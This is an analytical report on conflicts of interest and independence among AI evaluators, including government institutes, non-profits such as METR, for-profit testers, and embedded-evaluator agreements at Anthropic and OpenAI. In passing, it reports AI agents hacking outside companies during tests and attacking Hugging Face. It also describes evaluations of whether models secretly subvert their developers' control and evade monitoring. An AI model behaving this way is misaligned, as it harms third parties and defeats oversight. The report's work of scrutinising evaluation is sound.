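Most of the leading models that UK AISI tests are also foreign, so its criticism does less harm to domestic companies than CAISI's would. A harder test would be its treatment of Google DeepMind, which is American-owned but has its headquarters and many employees in London. If the institute had similar access to DeepMind and OpenAI but reported DeepMind's faults less often or less fully, the department's mandate to promote growth would be a plausible explanation.

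Comparing the British and American institutes can't isolate the effect of their mandates. The American institute's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, so the British institute would probably publish more even if both had the same duties.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 within its digital policy department. The Office supports European AI research, helps companies adopt the technology, and enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Separate units handle promotion and enforcement but answer to the same leadership. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar arrangement in its later years.

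Unlike CAISI and UK AISI, the Office does not depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that dislikes a finding can't simply stop cooperating, but it has much more to gain from influencing the finding than under a voluntary arrangement. Companies regulated by nuclear and aviation agencies had the same incentive.

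The Office's promotional duty is meant to help European companies, but most of the leading models come from the United States. The duty could bias the Office in two ways, depending on whether officials take "industry" to mean the firms that make AI or the firms that use it. An official who wanted European developers to catch up might be strict with OpenAI and lenient with the French developer Mistral. One who wanted European businesses to get the best tools quickly might be lenient with both.

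Developers' duties under these rules began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. A few months of enforcement are too few to judge the Office. Researchers could start recording now how long the Office takes to act on similar faults in European and American models, and how often it publishes its reasons.

### A promoter that licenses the evaluators

Obernolte's bill would secure CAISI's legal position. Other federal proposals from 2026, the draft Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER AI Act, raise the bigger question of whether CAISI or the Commerce Department should license independent verification organisations (IVOs), the private bodies that would assess AI systems.

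Licensing would move the government one step away from each test. An official who wanted to help a developer could no longer soften a report directly and would need several IVOs to agree to be lenient. But the licensor decides who may evaluate, so a lenient licensing standard could affect every evaluation in the country. If developers can shop for an IVO, as bond issuers shopped for ratings, the licensor's minimum standard matters more than the quality of the best evaluator.

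The power to refuse or withdraw a licence would also increase the incentive to influence CAISI. At present it can report unfavourable findings to a developer but has no licence to withdraw. As a licensor, it would have powers closer to those of the older agencies, while remaining the office developers contact when they want help from the government. On its present budget, it would also struggle to oversee other inspectors while still testing models itself.

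A body that runs its own tests can tell whether an IVO's methods are any good, while a licensing office without testers might check only the IVO's paperwork. This is Carrigan's coordination argument, and it supports combining licensing with testing. It doesn't support adding the job of protecting American companies from foreign rules.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 President Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. The name follows an executive order, described in Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026), directing agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The force's purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report would be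 due in early February 2027 if the period is counted from the announcement.

The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Under its reported charter, the force is to advise on cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models, and on the harm that excessive regulation could do, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It will also consider whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards. Such a requirement would add a legal duty to a system that is otherwise mostly voluntary.

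A body that advises a president can reasonably weigh growth against safety, because someone has to. The conservative outlet RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reported that at its first meeting, the Super Intelligence Force asked the president's science and technology advisers to examine three areas of risk, including the control of models. It also discussed how to carry out the voluntary safety accord that six companies had signed at the White House. In November the Justice Department created its own task force to work with Clayton's against fraud and foreign interference (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). Democrats in Congress object that a task force is no substitute for enforceable safeguards.

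CAISSI's purpose remains unclear. In the November Associated Press story carried by the Argentine newspaper La Nación, Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked what role government testing would play if the largest companies also set up their own evaluation systems and hire outside evaluators. One possible answer is that CAISSI would give the force facts and leave others to weigh safety against growth. To trust that arrangement, outsiders would need to see the test results before the policy advice, or at least separately from it. They currently see neither the results nor the framework for producing them.

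## AI evaluators' funding, owners and other business

Taxpayers fund the American and British institutes. Private evaluators need money from donors, investors, customers or developers, any of whom may care how an evaluation turns out. Nobody has measured how much these interests change the results of AI evaluations. The evidence so far is a few surveys, New York City's experience with compulsory audits, and a handful of cases where an evaluator's ties or mistakes became public.

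### Surveys of the field

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, 2026), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, covers evaluators' social ties as well as their income. Kalkar and colleagues cite its finding of "much cultural or social entanglement" between many evaluators and developers' employees, who share networks and similar ideas about AI's risks. Bogen and her co-authors fear this could produce an ideological "monoculture".

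Payment may lead an evaluator to soften a finding, but shared beliefs can also leave dangers untested. Evaluators who all worry about the same few dangers may never test for others, and hiring a second evaluator from the same circle would not help. Industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights, according to the CDT study, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). CDT campaigns on civil rights, so it has its own reasons for wanting a broader agenda.

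Smith, McKenzie and Jones (2026) at Virginia State University conducted a survey on IVOs for a state commission. Kalkar and colleagues report that respondents rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification. Respondents thought IVOs were most useful where harm would be severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight was too weak. They rated a combination of IVOs and other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone for catching real harms.

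These answers show what people want from an IVO, but not whether IVOs would be accurate. The preference for expertise is hard to reconcile with CDT's concern, because the people with the most expertise often have the closest ties. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the necessary skills will probably have met during their careers (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

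Polls show strong public support for outside checks on AI, but the organisations behind them can have conflicts of interest too. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs and helped draft a federal bill on them, found that 67% of Americans had a positive impression of the idea. Quinnipiac University, which has no such stake, found that 86% favoured compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers even if development slowed. Few respondents are likely to have read an AI evaluation, so the polls are weak evidence of whether the public would trust a particular evaluator.

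### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, provides a longer record of AI audits that the audited party pays for. An employer that uses certain software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year and must publish a summary. The law bars anyone who helped build or use the software from auditing it, but lets the employer choose and pay the auditor.

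The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 / 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs does. An employer that disliked its audit could therefore conclude that the law did not apply and publish nothing. The published reports could then look better than the average audit even if every auditor was honest. Ratings shopping causes the same problem in finance.

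Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). They found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. A review published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 suggests that enforcement was also weak. New York City's enforcement agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

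This research shows that employers had so much control over whether an audit took place and became public that an auditor's independence often made no difference. It is not evidence of biased findings, because none of it repeated the audits to see whether the auditors had been too lenient. Some auditors wanted stricter rules for themselves. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) described a new association whose principles would bar auditors from financial ties to the firms they audit. Its members would have needed another source of income, since New York's law relied on employers hiring auditors.

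A client can also exaggerate an honest report. Before New York's law existed, HireVue, which sells hiring software, announced that an audit had found its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". According to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* (2021), the report contained no analysis of the software's code or training data. The auditor had mainly asked HireVue's teams, its customers and others about possible harms. That could be useful work, but readers of the announcement would probably have expected a technical test.

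### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 the non-profit research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI systems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25%, when no earlier model had scored above 2%. Epoch revealed around the same time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

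The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December 2024, OpenAI may have given its model more computing time, and the two tests used different sets of problems.

The case clearly shows poor disclosure, which Epoch acknowledged as a mistake, but it does not show that Epoch chose problems to suit OpenAI or marked them generously. Even if the score was fair, the late disclosure was harmful because readers could not know, between the benchmark's release and the o3 announcement, that a developer whose models it would test had paid for it. A written ban on training would have been easier to enforce than a verbal one, though outsiders would still have struggled to check whether OpenAI complied.

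Epoch now lists donations of $70,000 or more on its *Support Us* page. The largest listed donation from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving is $22.7 million for general support in October 2026. Donations that large make Epoch less dependent on AI developers. However, OpenAI commissioned Epoch's math benchmark, FrontierMath, and a list of donations might not include payments for commissioned work.

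### LMArena and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

LMArena ranks chatbots by asking visitors to its website which of two anonymous answers they prefer. It began as a university project and became a company in 2025, when it raised $100 million from investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment arm.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that LMArena had let a few large developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the scores they chose. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from visitors' votes, which developers can use to train models to win more votes.

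Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if every version is equally good. Suppose luck in the voting spreads scores around a model's true score with a standard deviation of 10 points. A developer that enters one version will get the true score on average, but the best of 27 equally good versions will average about 20 points above it. On LMArena's scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons, which can be enough to move a model up several places in a crowded ranking. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model and received scores 17 points apart, so this much luck is plausible.

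LMArena replied that its policy on private testing had been public for a year, that any developer could submit several versions, and that the paper contained factual errors, including an undercount of open models. New votes after a model's release would reduce the part of its score that came from luck, but would not remove the advantage of having tried 27 versions to learn what voters like.

Singh's co-authors included researchers at Cohere, a developer whose models competed on LMArena, so the critics also had a commercial interest. Their evidence shows unequal testing and poor disclosure, since visitors could not see how many versions a developer had tried before publishing a score. It does not show that the site altered votes or favoured developers that paid it. The site's rules alone were enough to help the largest developers, because those developers had the most versions to try.

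Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which reached second place. The publicly released version later ranked about thirtieth. LMArena published the votes, changed its rules and said that Meta had not made the difference clear. LMArena thus corrected a misleading result that had favoured a large developer, which is some evidence against a general bias towards such developers.

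### Irregular and the tests that escaped

Irregular is a for-profit company that measures how well AI systems can hack. It raised $80 million from investors in 2025. In 2026, its tests for Meta and Google led to break-ins at outside companies, and the break-ins became public only later. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a Reuters story of 18 September, based on Wall Street Journal reporting, that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and a BBC story that Meta was the latest firm to say its AI had hacked another company.

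A hacking test should never reach a real company, so these cases show a serious error in containment. They also raise a question about disclosure, because Irregular and the developer both had reasons to stay quiet. Irregular could lose customers who doubted its competence, and the developer could face lawsuits and bad publicity. The cases don't show that Irregular softened its findings to please a client.

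The delay may have had better reasons, such as giving the victims time to secure their systems. But a confidential contract makes it hard for outsiders to tell a justified delay from a self-serving one. Changing who pays for the testing would not fully solve this, because a donor-funded tester would also be embarrassed to have caused a break-in.

### Developers' own evaluations

Developers' own teams do most of the testing before a release. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, argues in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can complement but not replace these teams, because internal staff know their own systems best. But the developer that employs these staff also decides when testing has to end.

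In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, when they had previously had several months. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

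Both explanations could be right. A computer can run thousands of standard questions overnight, so a shorter test is not necessarily worse at measuring known abilities. Looking for unfamiliar dangers depends more on people having time to notice something odd and follow it up. The reports relied mostly on unnamed sources. They are good evidence of commercial pressure on the schedule but weak evidence of its effect on safety, because neither identified a danger that a longer test would have caught.

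SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before the model's release in 2026. NPR reported that SecureBio received four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

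Internal staff may also worry about talking to outsiders. CNBC (2026) reported that OpenAI fired three employees in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account, and outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what information was involved. Even so, if staff believe frank conversations could cost them their jobs, an outside evaluator will learn less from them.

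In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (April 2026), Hashim argued that no developer should decide whether its own model is safe to release. His argument concerns the final decision, so a developer could keep its internal testing team and let someone else decide whether the team had had enough time.

### METR's finances

METR, the non-profit that examined Anthropic's monitoring system and the Hugging Face attack, has gone further than most evaluators to avoid developers' money. It takes no payment from developers for its work with them and refuses donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. Donors provide most of its income, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office.

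In August 2026 METR announced that it had received commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC. Commitments may cover several years, so METR's annual income has not necessarily grown fivefold. Still, an organisation with that much support and fewer than 50 full-time staff can more easily withstand losing a developer's cooperation than one that depends on fees.

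METR accepts free use of developers' models. Its *Featured Research* page lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as having provided access and tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for use. In one report, METR acknowledged that this free use and its work with unreleased models incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

In their framework, Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but they count credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. METR could probably use its new donations to buy many of the tokens it now gets free. But it could not buy access to an unreleased model from a developer that refused to cooperate, so that access is probably a stronger reason than the free tokens for METR to stay on good terms with developers.

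### The dispute over indirect ties

David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, AFP reported. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

METR has received donations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended.

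METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and that people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. It has since adopted a policy of weighing potential bias against the skills an evaluation needs. The experiments with jars of coins suggest that readers who are told of such ties still do not know how much to discount the results.

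In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) extends the criticism to much of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that those charities support evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the money comes from donors associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and often prioritises AI risk.

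He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were environmental groups funded through an intermediary charity. His standard, taken from METR's own policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every conflict would have materially less trust in an assessment. An evaluator can fail this standard even if it hasn't changed any findings.

This is a reasonable test of public trust but a poor guide to how biased an evaluator is. A link on a chart of donors and staff can represent a large shareholding or a brief advisory post. A strict ban on such links would also exclude many people who know enough to do the work. Bak-Coleman says his chart is incomplete and asks readers to report errors.

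The two main criticisms of METR imply opposite errors. If its donors' investments or its staff's friendships influence it, METR is likely to be too lenient. If it shares effective altruists' fears about AI, it is likely to raise too many alarms. Tallinn could plausibly influence METR in either direction, because he profits if Anthropic succeeds but has funded work on the dangers of AI for more than a decade. Knowing that a tie exists is therefore not enough to correct for it.

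METR's record offers some evidence on leniency. Its *Featured Research* page lists six partnerships between late October 2025 and August 2026, and four of them examined Anthropic alone. METR published unwelcome findings in at least one of these, the test of Anthropic's monitoring. But METR would lose a large part of its work on unreleased systems if Anthropic stopped cooperating. Anthropic may account for so many of the partnerships because it is more willing than its rivals to give evaluators access. If so, its openness has given it more influence over METR than its rivals have.

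A better check would compare METR's conclusions about Anthropic with those of an evaluator that has different donors and saw the same evidence. If METR were consistently more favourable than the other evaluator to Anthropic, but not to other developers, its ties would be a plausible cause.

### A for-profit comparison

Vals AI, a company that measures how well AI models perform professional tasks, has a different kind of backing:

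| | METR | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-profit | For-profit |
| Money announced in August 2026 | About $71 million in commitments | $40 million from investors |
| Staff | Fewer than 50 full-time | About 30 |
| Main subject | Dangerous abilities and developers' safeguards | Performance on professional tasks |
| Financial pressure | Keeping donors | Increasing sales and the value of the company |

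Investors valued Vals at $400 million, and its revenue had already reached eight times its 2025 total, according to Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*. Andreessen Horowitz, which led the round, also owns stakes in the AI developers OpenAI, xAI and Mistral. In *Investing in Vals*, the firm writes that every market eventually needs an "independent scorekeeper". If shared investors are a reason to doubt METR, they are a stronger reason to doubt Vals, because a shareholder usually has more power over a company than a donor has over a charity.

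8VC, another investor, compares Vals to credit rating agencies in *Announcing Our Investment in Vals* and calls such instrument makers "independent by construction". The comparison is less reassuring than 8VC intends, because rating agencies had an incentive to inflate ratings once they began charging the issuers they rated. Whether Vals has the same incentive depends on its customers. A bank that pays for help choosing a model wants accurate scores, while a developer that pays for a ranking would prefer a high one.

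A misleading score could soon damage Vals' reputation, because its customers use the models every day and will notice if a highly rated one does poor work. METR's readers can't use everyday experience to check a judgement that a model is unlikely to escape its developer's control.

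## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI: the terms compared

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. Until then, outsiders had worked inside these companies only on short visits with a narrow purpose. This access would give evaluators much of the knowledge previously available only to developers' own teams, but the promises did not settle who would pay, what evaluators could see or what they could publish.

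OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that July, putting both OpenAI and Anthropic under pressure. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the attack contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, whose warnings reached lawmakers. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down, with embedded evaluators as the first step. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, he wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access the same day. AFP reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of entities control the oversight.

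On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord gives no clear instructions for these reviews, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, so each company could largely decide for itself what to offer. Anthropic made its original promise more than two weeks before the accord, so the accord can't explain that promise, though it may have made it harder to drop.

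### Five conditions in an open letter

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories set five conditions for a credible arrangement:

- Developers should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator should keep full editorial control and disclose its conflicts of interest.
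- Each developer should host several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, and be able to speak directly to the company's board. Developers may redact reports only for a limited time and for narrow reasons, such as security and trade secrets.
- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such a dispute.
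- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff. Developers may still protect sensitive data that belongs to customers and other outsiders.

These conditions do not forbid a developer from paying its evaluator a flat fee. They are stricter about other business, which tempted New York's vehicle inspectors more than fees did.

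The signatories included the chief executive of Transluce and staff of METR and SecureBio, though all signed in a personal capacity. These three groups now evaluate Anthropic or OpenAI, and would gain from conditions that strengthened their bargaining position and excluded consultancies with other business to protect. The conditions are still a useful standard for comparing the agreements, because the signatories published them before most of the terms were known.

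### The terms side by side

Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture on the day of the open letter and its agreement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's announcement and Apollo's terms at length.

| | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
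|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Anthropic | METR | Unclear | METR | Unclear | Unclear |
| Other business or ties | Joint business group built around Claude | Free use of models | Unclear | Free use of models | Unclear | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |
| Access | Employee-like in the September announcement; more limited so far | Employee-like, except customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | Selected models, training data and staff | Versions and records of one training run | Selected models, and OpenAI's alignment tests and their results | Inner workings of models in training |
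| Length | Unclear | Meant to be ongoing | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks, with about eight more planned | Unclear |
| Who sets the scope | Tasks announced jointly | METR controls methods and criteria | Agreed beforehand, around four claims | Limited to one run; METR sets priorities within it | Agreed beforehand | Agreed beforehand |
| Right to publish | Anthropic approves reports by new evaluators | Yes, with no veto | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | Unclear | Nothing on models used only internally | Some lessons from the work |
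| Redactions | Unclear | Narrow categories; METR can object publicly | Confidential details; Apollo can explain the effect | Confidential details | Confidential details | Confidential details |

These agreements are only weeks old and have produced few published findings. The table therefore compares promises, and is little evidence of how the companies will behave when an evaluator finds something serious.

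### Accenture at Anthropic

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the firm's work at Anthropic. Its staff are to attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards, and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators could also report incidents and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments.

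Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money will build capacity for this kind of evaluation, while Accenture describes it more broadly as investment in AI safety. Neither company calls it a fee, so the figure doesn't show how much Anthropic will pay its evaluator.

Anthropic said it was paying Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", AFP reported. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the company wants the money to come from pooled or government sources in the long term, as it had proposed in a policy framework in June. Urgency is a reasonable argument for paying directly now, because a pooled fund needs contributors, an administrator and rules for assigning work, and no such fund was ready.

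Urgency is a weaker argument for choosing a business partner. Anthropic (2025) had announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group the previous December, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude. A report of a serious flaw in Claude could therefore make it harder for another part of Accenture to sell its services, a conflict similar to the one Enron's auditor had.

Investors seem to have valued the new partnership highly. Accenture's shares rose 6.65% around the announcement, according to ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026). The rise added about $7.5 billion to Accenture's market value, based on the profit and earnings per share in the same article, though some of it may have had other causes. If shareholders expect that much from the partnership, Accenture has a reason to protect it, even if the evaluation itself earns little.

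Accenture does have advantages that a non-profit lacks. It has about 799,000 employees, far more than METR, and it knows how businesses use AI. It also has about 9,000 clients, so it could survive a quarrel with Anthropic. If Claude caused a disaster at one of those clients, Accenture would probably share the blame, which gives it some reason to find flaws early.

The joint business group nevertheless seems to breach the open letter's condition on other significant business. Tom's Guide also pointed out this conflict in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture also does not yet have the freedom to publish that the letter requires. Anthropic told Reuters in October that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. The agreement does better on variety because it is not exclusive and Anthropic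 has added other evaluators.

### METR at Anthropic

METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to the open letter's conditions. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute them publicly without revealing what was removed.

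Anthropic reached these terms after some bargaining. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. One said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators already known to it controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

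The letter's condition on access allows exceptions only for other people's data, so excluding model architecture does not meet it. According to Clubic, Anthropic worries that the evaluators might also work for rivals and leak its designs, but says it generally tries to share architectural details when they are really necessary for a risk assessment. This compromise is understandable because the designs are commercially valuable. However, Anthropic still decides when METR needs the information, and an evaluator may not know enough about a hidden design to argue that it matters.

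The agreement also bars the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects, from seeing the material of METR's team at Anthropic. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents the team's colleagues from fully checking its reasoning, and colleagues are often the most likely to notice that an evaluator has grown too sympathetic to the host company.

METR has the top level of access in a system with three:

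| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| 3 | Employee-like | Similar to level 2 | METR |

Anthropic wants new evaluators to show that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills before they get more access. This is sensible, but it gives evaluators a reason to avoid offending Anthropic in their first report. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish afterwards. SecureBio might worry that a harsh review, even an accurate one, would hurt its chances of getting either. Anthropic could reduce this worry by saying in advance exactly what an evaluator has to do to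 qualify, and by letting someone else decide whether it has done so.

METR's reviews may offer an early test of whether better access changes what an evaluator finds. METR's updates page lists a May review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and a November review of the same section in the August report. The six METR staff gained their new access between the two reviews. If METR identified problems in the later review that only an insider could have seen, that would support embedding evaluators. A more favourable review would be harder to interpret, because Anthropic's practices could have improved in the meantime.

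### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI divided the work by subject. Apollo is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce is checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

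ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI promised assessors "deep access" to its internal models and systems, and linked the work to its commitments under the White House accord. Depending on the task, assessors may see source code, training data and unfinished models, and talk to the engineers responsible. The announcement came as California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control over its agents.

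This is much more access than most outside evaluators get, but less than the employee-like access Altman promised. Thezvi points out that the assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging and can talk only to some of its staff, and that none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI must also approve each member of an assessor's team. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase and plans longer ones, so it may still fulfil Altman's promise, but it could also let the agreements expire.

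#### Apollo's terms

Apollo has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. It is to test four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

Apollo will publish two reports on these demanding claims, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

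Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could look for evidence in system records. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can disclose that refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule stops casual or mistaken remarks from becoming published findings. But OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to and can withhold information because of security risks, trade secrets or technical difficulty, so it influences what Apollo hears and can prove.

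These terms could easily lead to disputes over what Apollo may examine. Almost any important internal system could raise a security or trade-secret concern, and under the agreement OpenAI judges whether that concern outweighs the assessor's need to know.

#### METR, Transluce and Goodfire

METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed scope was "less expansive". METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen training run, which is OpenAI's largest. That run is a sensible place to start because it may produce some of the company's most capable models. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring system, but not yet on the test's scope.

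METR's agreements give it broad access at Anthropic but access to only one training run at OpenAI. METR's donors, staff and payment policy are the same in both cases, so they can't easily explain the difference. The developers' choices are a more likely explanation, although METR may also have asked the two companies for different things.

Transluce's first assessment lasts only six weeks, and Transluce cannot publicly share its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders have no other way to examine. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the assessment with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, with broader access. The prospect of a better second assignment could influence the first report, much as the prospect of higher levels of access could at Anthropic.

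Goodfire's work is hard to describe as independent evaluation. OpenAI says that its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings and will use them to improve safety, and thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. If Goodfire later judged a model it had helped debug, it would be reviewing its own work. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Its refusal suggests that it values its independence, though it may still hope for another offer.

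OpenAI's arrangement meets the open letter's condition on variety better than it meets the others. Four organisations with different methods are less likely than one to overlook a danger. But each sees a different part of the company, so they can rarely check each other's conclusions. The signatories also wanted evaluators to say where they disagree, which is hard when no two have examined the same evidence.

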